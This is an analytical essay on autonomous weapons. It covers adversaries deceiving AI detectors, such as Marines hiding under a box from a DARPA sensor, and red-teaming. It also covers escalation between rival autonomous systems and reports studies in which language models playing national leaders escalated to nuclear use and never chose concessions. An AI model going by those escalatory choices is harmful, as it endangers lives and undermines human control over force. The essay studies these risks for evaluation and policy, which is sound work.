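Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a trial of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to warn a squad when people approached. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, engineers spent six days collecting data on a squad of Marines walking around in front of the system. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

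All eight Marines fooled the robot. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind fir branches. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that the pair under the box could be heard giggling. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation that the AI had learned to detect humans walking and had no examples of them doing anything else. He adds that a person would easily have seen through the tricks.

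Eight people are a small sample, and some of them worked in pairs. Still, if the detector had caught even half of such attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of all eight getting through would have been 1 in 256. The more serious limitation is that the Marines had supplied the training data, so they knew what it did and didn't include, an advantage few enemies would start with.

DARPA told Business Insider that the test used an early prototype, and that in the next experiment the team's detection ability exceeded expectations in a much harder environment. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has improved since. We can therefore infer little from the trial about how well a current detector would do. It is more useful as an example of how quickly motivated people can find a gap between what a system has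 learned and what its designers wanted it to do, since these Marines found one in a day.

### Satellite-guided shells in Ukraine

Ukraine has used Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses satellite navigation to steer towards coordinates that people chose before firing. Russian forces adapted by jamming the navigation signals.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a statement to Congress that Excalibur shells quickly became less accurate in Ukraine. Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes him as saying that they hit their targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 per cent after six weeks. That decline raises the average number of shells needed for each hit from between one and two to about 17. Patt also said that a new weapon has only about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures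 emerge.

Other accounts agree on the direction but differ on the details. Confidential Ukrainian assessments put the shells' success rate at more than 50 per cent in early 2023, based on direct visual observation (TurDef's *U.S. weapons lose effectiveness against Russian jamming*). The Washington Post, which obtained the assessments, reports that they show the rate falling to less than 10 per cent over several months, after which Ukraine's army abandoned the shells (Sun Journal). The New York Times saw one of two Ukrainian reports, and its article, carried by The Japan Times (2024), describes a similar decline for a ground-launched guided bomb. The Kyiv Post gives a worst case of one hit in 19 rounds but cautions that other factors may have contributed.

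These four accounts may rely partly on the same data, so they may not be independent confirmations. Crews might also have fired at harder targets later in the war, which would lower the hit rate without any jamming. But a change of targets alone probably doesn't explain a fall from more than half to less than a tenth, and the Ukrainian assessments pointed to jamming.

Excalibur isn't an autonomous weapon. A person chooses the target, and the shell has no software for recognising targets, so its decline is evidence of how fast an enemy can adapt, not of failings in AI. A shell that recognised its target with a camera wouldn't need satellites for the last stretch, but its accuracy would then depend on recognition software, and the enemy could start learning how to mislead that software.

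The early figures can also mislead weapons buyers. The planners of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare command want combat performance to help decide which systems to buy in large numbers. An army that placed a large order based on Excalibur's first two weeks would have expected ten times as many hits as it later got.

### Can red teams find the flaws first?

A military can look for a weapon's weaknesses before an enemy does by using a red team, a group of its own people who play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. The Marines were in effect a red team, and the attacker that beat KataGo was an automated one. Both found weaknesses that ordinary use had missed.

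As a rough illustration, suppose a weapon has ten exploitable flaws and a red team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is only about 11 per cent. But the enemy can exploit only the flaws it finds. If it has a 30 per cent chance of finding each flaw, its chance of finding at least one falls from 97 per cent to 46 per cent once engineers have fixed everything the red team found. The real benefit may be larger, since flaws that a good red team misses are probably hard for the enemy to find as well.

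A red team can be worth its cost even though it cannot certify that a weapon is safe. The result depends on how much freedom the team has. If a programme manager gives it two days and a list of permitted tactics, a report that it found no failures is poor evidence of safety. The report also has to reach the people who can act on it, which didn't happen when tests before 2003 showed that Patriot misclassified targets.

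### Do several sensors help?

A weapon that combines a camera, a heat sensor and radar should be harder to fool than one with a camera alone, because the enemy has to produce false readings on more sensors. How much harder depends on how the weapon combines the readings, and on whether the enemy wants it to overlook a real target or to attack something harmless or friendly.

Suppose the enemy can fool each of three sensors 30 per cent of the time, independently, in whichever direction it likes.

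| The weapon attacks if | Enemy hides a real target | Enemy provokes a wrong attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors agree | 66% | 3% |
| At least two agree | 22% | 22% |
| Any one detects a target | 3% | 66% |

A commander who fears hitting friendly forces should want all three sensors to agree before the weapon fires, and accept that the enemy can often hide. A ship's crew under missile attack might reasonably choose to fire when any one sensor detects a target. In the Ukraine and Marine cases, weapons and detectors missed their targets, but neither case shows an enemy causing an attack on the wrong target. That kind of deception may be harder, or enemies may have had less reason to try it, since most people under attack mainly want to avoid being hit.

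The calculation also assumes the sensors fail independently. Smoke may affect a camera and a heat sensor together, and the software that interprets both may have learned from the same unrepresentative examples. Tseng and colleagues found that a different kind of network also had KataGo's weakness. They suspect the training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely encounters such rings. Adding a second sensor or program therefore gives less protection if the training for both has the same gap.

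### How fast would updates have to be?

An army can also learn from combat and keep changing its weapons, but the benefit depends on how quickly it adapts compared with the enemy. In a rough illustration based on Patt's figures, a weapon hits 70 per cent of the time for two weeks, then its hit rate falls steadily to 6 per cent by the end of the sixth week and stays there. In this example, each update restores the full 70 per cent, and the enemy then begins adapting again.

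| Weeks between updates | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 62% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 12 | 27% |
| 26 | 16% |
| 52 | 11% |

By this calculation, a force that updates its weapons monthly keeps most of their value, while one that updates them yearly loses most of it. Real updates may not restore all the lost value, and the enemy may find the next countermeasure faster or slower than the last. But the result explains why armies at war care so much about being able to change software quickly.

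The enemy's countermeasures also create pressure to skip testing. If engineers need four weeks to write an update and two more to test it, the weapon is updated every six weeks and its hit rate averages 49 per cent instead of 62. Commanders will see the lost hits immediately, but they may not see the benefit of the tests.

The risk of skipping tests depends on what the update changes. A new way of resisting jamming may at worst make a drone miss, but a change to its target-recognition software may make it attack the wrong targets. An army could reasonably send out anti-jamming updates quickly and hold back target-recognition updates, or keep a human in the loop until the new software has a track record. Richard and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. They think some evidence can be gathered only in service, so the decision to field a system has to be revisited while it is in use.

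### Aren't humans deceived too?

Soldiers have long fallen for decoys, disguises and ambushes, so a fair comparison would test people and machines against the same adapting enemy. People also make mistakes when no one is trying to deceive them, as the Vincennes crew did when it misjudged an airliner. If a machine succeeds 52 per cent of the time against a clever enemy and a human succeeds 45 per cent, replacing the machine with the human would lower the success rate.

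People may do better than machines against unfamiliar tricks. Human amateurs can beat the program that beat KataGo, and almost any sentry would be suspicious of a cardboard box with giggling coming from inside it. People know things about the world that weren't in the training data, and they can become suspicious partway through an encounter. But sentries also get tired, while a detector works as well at four in the morning as at noon. If the same Marines had spent another day trying to sneak past human guards, the results could have been compared directly.

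The best arrangement is often one where the enemy has to deceive both the machine and the operator, provided the operator can see the camera picture and not only the machine's conclusion.

Deceiving a weapon also has drawbacks for the enemy. Jammers use power and can give away their position, and troops can't travel far by somersaulting. A cheap drone that succeeds only 52 per cent of the time may still be a good weapon if it forces the enemy to take such measures and its failures are harmless misses, but that success rate would be disastrous if the failures were attacks on civilians or friendly troops.

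### One flaw in thousands of machines

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones every day for 100 days, and 1 per cent of their attacks hit the wrong target. If the errors are independent, there will be about ten wrong attacks each day and hardly ever more than 20. But if the errors all come from a shared flaw that affects every drone in a condition that arises on one day in 100, there will typically be 99 days with no wrong attacks and one day with 1,000.

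Both kinds of weapon have the same average failure rate, so a commander can't use it to tell which kind they have. Thirty days of tests would have a 74 per cent chance of missing the dangerous condition altogether, in which case the weapon would have a perfect record. An enemy who discovered the condition could try to create it on the day when failure would do the most damage, instead of waiting for it to arise by chance.

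A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software until someone changes it. An enemy has to fool soldiers separately, because each has different experience and stands in a different place, so one may notice that something is wrong when another doesn't.

Soldiers can share weaknesses too, because armies train them to think alike. Patriot crews, for example, shared the habit of trusting the system. Identical machines can also be fixed faster, since a single correction can reach all of them overnight, while retraining thousands of soldiers takes months. How much that speed helps depends on how many attacks take place between the enemy's discovery of the flaw and the repair. If an army uses its 1,000 drones over several months, most of them may get the correction in time, but none will if it launches them all within ten minutes.

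Using a mixture of different software seems to protect well against an enemy who merely copies a trick, but much less against one who understands why it works. Without further training, the attacker that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo won only 6 per cent against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. But Wang and colleagues report that human players who understood the ring attack beat both of those programs and several others.

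A commander can also send the first 50 drones, check what they hit and hold the other 950 until the results look right. A shared flaw would then cause at most 50 wrong attacks. The pause loses some of the speed and surprise that made the large attack appealing, and it works only if reports come back from the target area, which heavy jamming may prevent.

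## What happens when two sides' autonomous systems meet?

When two rivals send autonomous systems to the same stretch of sea, each system reacts to the other's reactions. Neither side can try this out before a war, because each keeps its software secret and may change it at any time. Engineers can instead test against a copy of their own system or a stand-in built from intelligence reports. Sauer thinks the events such systems could set off between them "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen".

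CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) distinguishes accidental escalation, which starts with a mishap, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side does what it planned and the other responds in a way the first didn't expect. Two autonomous systems could cause inadvertent escalation even if both work as designed.

### Two patrol boats

Imagine two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies. Each boat's software rates the other's behaviour on a scale where 1 is a turn towards it and 100 is an attack, and then replies with an action of equal strength. But the designers on both sides preferred overestimating a threat to underestimating it, so each boat rates what it sees 20 per cent too high. Every reply is then 1.2 times as strong as the action before it, and after n replies the strength has grown from 1 to

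1.2ⁿ

This passes 100 at the 26th reply. If the boats reply once a second, they go from a turn to an attack in 26 seconds. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to notice the pattern, understand it and call the boat off will be too late.

| Each reply is stronger by | Number of replies to reach an attack | Can a supervisor who needs 30 seconds stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | Yes, with 65 seconds to spare |
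| 10% | 49 | Yes, with 19 seconds to spare |
| 20% | 26 | No |
| 50% | 12 | No |

If the boats replied ten times a second, the supervisor would be too late in every row.

The two boats may also differ. Suppose the first replies at 1.2 times the strength it meets and the second at 0.8 times. Each pair of replies then multiplies the strength by 0.96, so the encounter fades. If the second boat actually replies at 0.9 times, each pair multiplies the strength by 1.08, and the encounter grows into an attack in about two minutes. The first navy's engineers could measure their own boat correctly but slightly underestimate the other, setting its stand-in to 0.8. They could then run hundreds of tests and see every encounter fade.

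### The crash of 6 May 2010

Something similar has happened in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the two American regulators that investigated, the company used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the extra trading by selling faster.

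The futures fell by about 5 per cent in less than five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling a little longer, and some briefly sold for a cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close, but it ended the day only about 3 per cent down. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still argue about how much the one seller mattered. A British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel.

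In June 2010 the regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced the rule with moving price bands, and nobody can trade outside them. Trading in the whole market now stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7 per cent.

The comparison with weapons holds in one important respect. Several owners had each written a program that made sense by itself and kept its code secret, so nobody had tested the programs together. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he fears a "flash war" of the same kind, and that the main difference is that nobody can call a timeout in war. An exchange can stop everyone because every order passes through it, and it can cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship.

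Markets also have people who make money by buying cheap shares after a crash, which helps reverse it. But after an exchange of fire, the people who take over from the machines find wreckage and perhaps bodies, and many of them will want to retaliate.

Physical limits make war safer than trading in this respect. Two drones that start 10 kilometres apart and fly at each other at 20 metres per second each need more than four minutes to meet. A patrol boat with eight missiles can fire only eight times. Fighting at sea has no equivalent of 27,000 trades in 14 seconds, except perhaps in jamming and cyber attacks, where distance and ammunition don't slow either side.

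But a few shots may be enough to decide a naval battle. CNAS argues that in naval missile warfare the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, and that a smaller fleet can become the larger one within minutes. A navy that believes this has a reason to build systems that respond quickly and strongly, which is the worst combination in the patrol-boat example. Each side could lose a ship within half a minute, before any person has decided anything, and the two governments would then have to work out what happened. A whole war fought by machines in seconds seems unlikely.

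### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether conflicts escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

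The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has published an account of the game's moves. Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent aircraft and other forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft taking part in the hunt. In response, the allies sank a Chinese submarine, killing its crew, who were the first people to die in the game. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The Americans were considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers when the game ended.

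RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Foundation's account better supports two other causes: the Americans couldn't tell what China's AI was trying to do, and attacking uncrewed machines seemed a small step to the Chinese side. People in Japan and the United States deliberately chose the action that killed people, and nothing in the account suggests that they lacked time to think about it.

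RAND also compared different mixes of people and machines. It judged escalation least likely when humans make the decisions and most of the forces at risk are machines, which roughly described Japan and the United States. The most dangerous mix had machines making the decisions and people at risk, and China was closer to that. But China's approach also gave it the initiative, while its opponents mostly reacted. Players on both sides could conclude that the more dangerous arrangement also has advantages.

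This was one game, and other players might have chosen differently. In early 2023, CSIS ran a more controlled test with human players, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. CSIS varied how much AI the players' rival had and found no observable effect on the players' strategy. That is some evidence against the idea that AI makes leaders behave differently in a crisis. But the test was about how people act when they think a rival has AI, so it can't show what two real systems would do to each other.

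### Language models in simulated crises

More recent studies let AI make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident. The models reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model. The available actions included eight kinds of concession, but no model ever chose one, even when losing.

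One of Payne's games shows why watching a rival may not reveal how it will behave. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint over 18 turns. Its opponent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, cited this restraint in predicting a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had observed its actual opponent rather than a stand-in, but only before the deadline arrived.

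Other results suggest that the design of the game matters a lot. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers don't claim to know which difference from Payne's games mattered.

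Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions about 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers but threatened it in 8 to 22 per cent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others.

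Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games that long. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its games. The number of turns explains only part of the gap between the studies, and the rest may come from having an opponent, a deadline or a game to win.

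These studies concern software that might advise a president or a general. The gun on a ship follows rules about speed and distance, so the percentages can't predict whether it would fire at a passing boat. But the results suggest two checks for any system that recommends or chooses the use of force. Testers should vary the objective they give it, since a system that avoids escalation under one objective may escalate under another. They should also repeat each test, because a single result may not be typical.

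### "Don't start a war"

Troops can follow the order that Scharre described, to defend themselves without starting a war, but it would be very hard to program. An engineer could turn the first half into a rule that a boat fires on whoever fires on it. The second half depends on whether the other side's shot was a mistake, how its government will interpret return fire, and whether one boat is worth a war. An officer aboard one of the patrol boats might have noticed that the two vessels were only provoking each other, and turned away. Scharre thinks adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it "much more brittle".

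People don't always show such judgment, even when they have far longer than 30 seconds to decide. CNAS mentions the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns convinced Americans that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. The attack seems never to have happened, but the incident helped bring the United States into open war with North Vietnam.

Autonomous machines may also make restraint easier, because nobody dies when one is lost. CNAS calls uncrewed systems a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step that a government can take or tolerate more easily than an attack on people. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and the drone crashed, but the two countries didn't start fighting. Wong says the first human deaths in her game "really raised the temperature", which also supports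 this view.

However, a rival may attack a drone more readily for the same reason. Suppose shooting down a crewed aircraft leads to wider fighting 40 per cent of the time, and shooting down a drone only 5 per cent. If rivals shoot down drones more than ten times as often as they would crewed aircraft, wider fighting will break out more often overall (10 × 5 per cent is already more than 40 per cent). In RAND's game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Uncrewed losses probably make restraint easier after any single incident, but whether they make war less likely depends on how many more incidents there are.

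### Limits on return fire

A navy can reduce the danger by limiting what its systems may do without a person's approval. In the patrol-boat example, suppose one boat may not go above 10 on the scale until an officer approves. The other boat replies at 12, the first stays at 10, and the exchange stops growing, even though only one navy set a limit. CNAS lists a machine's programmed rules for returning fire among the things rivals can't readily verify, so a limit that worked only if both sides had it would be much harder to rely on.

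Waiting for approval to fire back leaves the navy's boat exposed if the other side really means to attack. On a peacetime patrol, the navy may lose an uncrewed boat. On a crewed warship, people could die, but the ship could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically while an officer decides whether to fire at the ship that launched them. Intercepting a missile is much less likely to kill anyone on the other side than firing at their ship.

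### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In his interview with Harvard International Review, Scharre suggests the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. According to CNAS, that agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions between the two navies, although Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s.

Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that some require lookouts at all hours, which an uncrewed ship can't have, and others cover only ships and aircraft with people aboard. CNAS wants governments to extend these rules to uncrewed systems. It also recommends shared radio frequencies, a signal that a machine is out of its owner's control, and promises by governments not to blind each other's navigation sensors or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. It favours rules about what the other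 side can observe, such as a vessel's position, speed, lights and broadcasts.

A minimum-distance rule would be easy to check and would give supervisors more time. If two boats have to stay 2 kilometres apart and each can travel at 10 metres per second, they need at least 100 seconds to reach each other. The supervisor who needed 30 seconds would then have time to prevent a collision or a boarding, though distance gives much less protection against missiles.

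CNAS and the Hoover Institution, another American think tank, tried out such rules in a tabletop exercise about a crisis with China. Breaking Defense reports that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt them even if China refused or cheated. That makes sense for rules that mainly prevent collisions, since a boat that steers predictably is safer whatever the other boat does, but less sense for a promise to stay out of an area that a rival then occupies.

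No such agreement will stop a government that wants to fight. China and India had several agreements to keep weapons away from their border, and their troops still killed one another there in 2020. CNAS thinks the agreements may have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Its own proposal would let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, and CNAS expects that one or both might do so in a full-blown crisis.

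States can at least make modest commitments. Scharre complained in the interview that neither China nor Russia had publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which he considered a minimum. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and Russia, had made that promise in some form by 2026.

### Hotlines

A direct line between military commands is too slow to stop a 26-second exchange like the one in the patrol-boat example, because an officer first has to find the right person and an interpreter. A call can still prevent the next exchange if someone answers, and there will often be time to make it because ships need time to move and reload. In March 2024, CNAS wrote that the United States and China weren't using links like those of the Cold War, and that China seemed to regard such contacts as a reward for good behaviour.

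The person who answers also has to believe the caller. In Payne's games, some players had accidents that their opponents took for deliberate attacks, and a navy that blames a software error is in the same position. It could make its claim more believable by ordering every boat with that software back to port during the call. The other side could check this by radar, and a navy planning a second attack would be unlikely to recall its boats.

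## Where is autonomy judged acceptable, and on what grounds?

Navies have let some guns fire without human approval since about 1980, and mines have worked that way for much longer. Few governments object to most of these weapons, and the main proposals for a treaty would limit many of them without banning them.

### Defence against missiles and rockets

Phalanx, an American gun that entered service in 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar finds an approaching object, its computer checks the object's speed and path against set criteria, and the gun fires until the target breaks up. This happens within a mile or two of the ship and takes a few seconds. The crew switches on the automatic mode when it expects an attack and can switch it off.

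The Phalanx gun has stopped real missiles, but it has also hit friendly ships. In January 2024, the Phalanx on the American destroyer Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. During the 1991 Gulf War, a frigate's Phalanx fired at metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx hit a target drone, kept firing as the drone fell, and killed an officer on another ship.

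Leaving the gun off has cost more lives than these accidents did. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby, and killed 37 sailors. The gun might have missed, but the comparison helps explain why navies accept automatic fire. If M is the number of deaths from a missile that gets through, W the number from a wrong shot, and p the chance that an approaching object is a missile, then firing saves lives on average when

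p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a missile would kill 37 people and the object might instead be an aircraft with a crew of two, the gun should fire if there is even a 5 per cent chance that the object is a missile. If it might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, as in the Vincennes case, the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

An airliner will rarely fly straight at a warship within a mile or two, so the second choice seldom arises with Phalanx. It can arise with Aegis, because its missiles reach much further. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how crews can set Aegis to fire automatically at some kinds of threat while keeping human approval for others, and how a single switch blocks all firing. American Aegis ships have shot down many Houthi missiles and drones since 2023, but public accounts rarely specify which mode the crews used, so the automatic mode's record in combat is largely unknown.

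Since 2005 the US Army has also used a version of Phalanx on land to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, because falling bullets, which are harmless over the sea, could kill people in a nearby town.

Tank crews have even less time to react. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second. Trophy, an Israeli system, detects it by radar and fires a burst of metal pellets into its path. Israel has used Trophy in combat since 2011, and the American, British and German armies have bought it. Israeli sources say it has saved many tanks, but there are few independent counts. The main danger is that the pellets or the exploding grenade may hurt soldiers walking beside the tank. Armies deal with this mostly by teaching infantry to keep their distance.

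A vehicle's crew cannot veto one of Trophy's shots in the half-second available. Strictly speaking, humans are therefore out of the loop for each engagement, although the crew can switch the system off between attacks. Few people object, which suggests that a human's power to stop a weapon matters less when the weapon reaches only a few dozen metres and shoots at grenades.

### Weapons that search for a target

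Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s, is harder to accept. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars. Harpy circles there for hours, searches for signals that match its library of military radars, and dives into a radar emitting one. The crew knows what kind of object Harpy will attack but not which one.

China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought Harpy, but there is little public evidence of how it performs in war. Azerbaijan used a successor called Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. Harop also sends video to an operator who can pick the target, so its successes are weak evidence of how a munition that picks its own targets would perform.

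The US Navy once had a version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships in a similar way. It could fly beyond the horizon and look for a Soviet warship, but the Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. According to *Army of None*, officers doubted that they would know which ships were in the area by the time the missile arrived. They worried about hitting merchant ships, although no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons.

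Naval mines can wait for a target much longer than Harpy can. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, held a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. No navy is known to have used it in combat. Simpler mines have a bad record. In 1984, mines in the Red Sea damaged more than a dozen merchant ships from several countries.

A mine that recognises ship types should do better, but a long wait can undo much of the benefit. Suppose 50 merchant ships pass the mine each day, and it mistakes one in 10,000 for a warship. The chance that it attacks a merchant ship is 0.5 per cent in one day and about 36 per cent in 90 days.

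The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them, so states have already agreed to put a time limit on a weapon that fires by itself. They also accept mines partly because the users can warn ships to stay away, which nobody does for a munition that homes in on radars.

### Drones against drones, and terminal guidance

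In Ukraine, soldiers use small drones to bring down larger attack drones. Radars or microphones detect the attacker, a pilot flies the interceptor towards it, and on some models software steers the last stretch. Most of these interceptors are semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. They are popular because they cost a few thousand dollars each, while a Patriot missile costs millions. Ukrainian officials report many successes, but they rarely separate interceptors that a pilot steered to impact from those that software guided.

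Terminal guidance against ground targets, by contrast, has spread because of jamming. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that software takes over many drones in the war for the last 500 metres. This is the most widely accepted use, because a human picked the target. The experts in Geneva excluded it from their definition, provided the people carrying out the attack chose the target or the particular group of targets.

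Acceptance here depends on who chooses the target, but having a human choose doesn't by itself protect civilians. In the first half of 2026, drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan, according to a UN report that Mother Jones cites. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous. The figures don't distinguish operators' mistakes from deliberate strikes on civilians, and better software would help only with the mistakes.

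### What the accepted uses have in common

| Use | Target | Reach and duration | Can a human stop it? | Cost of waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and base guns | Missiles, rockets, drones | A mile or two, for seconds | Yes, though often not the first shot | Very high |
| Vehicle protection | Rockets and missiles | Tens of metres, for an instant | Only between attacks | Very high |
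| Radar hunters | Military radars | A large area, for hours | Often not | The radar may move or switch off |
| Mines that recognise ships | Warships or submarines | One place, for weeks or months | Usually not | A ship gets past |
| Drone interceptors | Drones | Several kilometres, for minutes | Usually | High only in large attacks |
| Terminal guidance | Whatever a human chose | The last few hundred metres | Sometimes | The link fails |

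The target is an object in every row except the last, where a human may choose a person as the target. Nothing harmless looks like an incoming missile, but on camera a wounded or surrendering soldier can look much like one who is still fighting. Limiting targets to objects therefore mainly reduces the risk of attacking the wrong thing. People can still die, since a warship may have 300 people aboard, and they can surrender too.

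A weapon that lacks one of the other features can partly make up for it with another. Nobody can stop Trophy in time, but it can't do much damage. A mine works for months without supervision, but its users can announce where it is. Harpy covers a large area for hours, and often nobody can call it back, so its acceptability depends almost entirely on how well it distinguishes military radars from everything else and on what is near those radars.

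A human activates every one of these weapons, so activation is a poor way to tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Activation matters only if the person knows roughly what the weapon will encounter. An officer who switches on Phalanx in the open sea has that knowledge. The officers who had the anti-ship Tomahawk thought they lacked it and did not launch the missile.

### A radar beside a hospital

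A military radar is a legitimate target for Harpy wherever it stands, but the laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Harpy can recognise a radar but not a hospital beside it, so a commander has to make that judgment before launch. For a fixed radar, the commander can check a map to see what is nearby. This is harder if the radar is on a lorry, because at 40 kilometres an hour it could be anywhere within 80 kilometres of its last known position after two hours.

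The commander could forbid attacks within 300 metres of any hospital. If an area of 400 square kilometres contains 20 hospitals, this rules out less than 6 square kilometres, or about 1.4 per cent. In open country the precaution sacrifices little, as long as the weapon can work out where the radar is before it dives. In a city the commander would also have to exclude schools and blocks of flats, which would leave little area where the weapon could attack.

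An enemy that learned of the rule might park its radars next to hospitals. That would break the law, but the attacker would still have a duty to the patients. An autonomous weapon that hunts radars therefore seems acceptable at sea or in thinly populated areas, but in a town a person should check each radar before the weapon attacks it, which calls for a semi-autonomous weapon.

### An interceptor over a city

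The argument for letting an interceptor fire automatically over a city is that an attack drone has nobody aboard and stopping it saves lives. The risks are that wreckage falls on people and that the object may not be a drone. Suppose an attack drone would kill three people on average, falling wreckage kills 0.3, and a light aircraft carries four. Shooting down a drone then saves 2.7 lives on average, and shooting down the aircraft kills 4.3 people. By the same formula as before, the interceptor should attack only if there is at least a 61 per cent chance that the object is a drone.

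Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so almost any unidentified aircraft approaching Kyiv is likely to be hostile, and the interceptor would pass easily. The same interceptor and software might fail near a busy airport in a country at peace. Crews would also need to know where their own side's helicopters were, information the Patriot crews lacked in 2003.

The case for skipping human approval is weaker for a city facing drones than for a ship facing missiles. In the 20 seconds an officer takes to check a target, a Shahed-type drone flying at about 50 metres per second covers one kilometre, while a missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 18 kilometres. Even if 100 drones arrive within ten minutes, four officers could check them all at 20 seconds each. A city that can't find four officers is short of staff, and it could reasonably prepare an automatic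 mode for attacks too large for its officers to check.

### Civilian cars in the target area

Suppose an army sends drones that recognise military lorries into an area with 40 lorries and 60 civilian cars. The software attacks 90 per cent of the lorries and mistakes 1 per cent of the cars for lorries. It hits 36 lorries and 0.6 cars on average, so fewer than 2 per cent of its attacks are wrong. The enemy then moves most of its soldiers into ordinary cars, so the area now has 10 lorries, 30 cars carrying soldiers and the same 60 civilian cars.

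| Software | Military vehicles hit | Civilian cars hit | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the enemy adapts | 36 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Unchanged, after the enemy adapts | 9.3 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Retrained to attack cars too | 36 | 54 | 60% |

The unchanged drones are still fairly safe for civilians, but their hits have fallen by three-quarters, so they are no longer much use. Competitive pressure becomes dangerous at this point, because a commander will want the software to target cars too. The drones would then hit as many military vehicles as before, but also 54 civilian cars, such as family cars or taxis.

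More training pictures can't solve this, because whether a car is a lawful target depends on who is using it, and that may not show from above. An operator who has watched soldiers load a car with rifles has information that the software lacks, though even that goes out of date once the soldiers get out. The army should keep the old target list or go back to human selection, and commanders should decide which before the hit rate drops.

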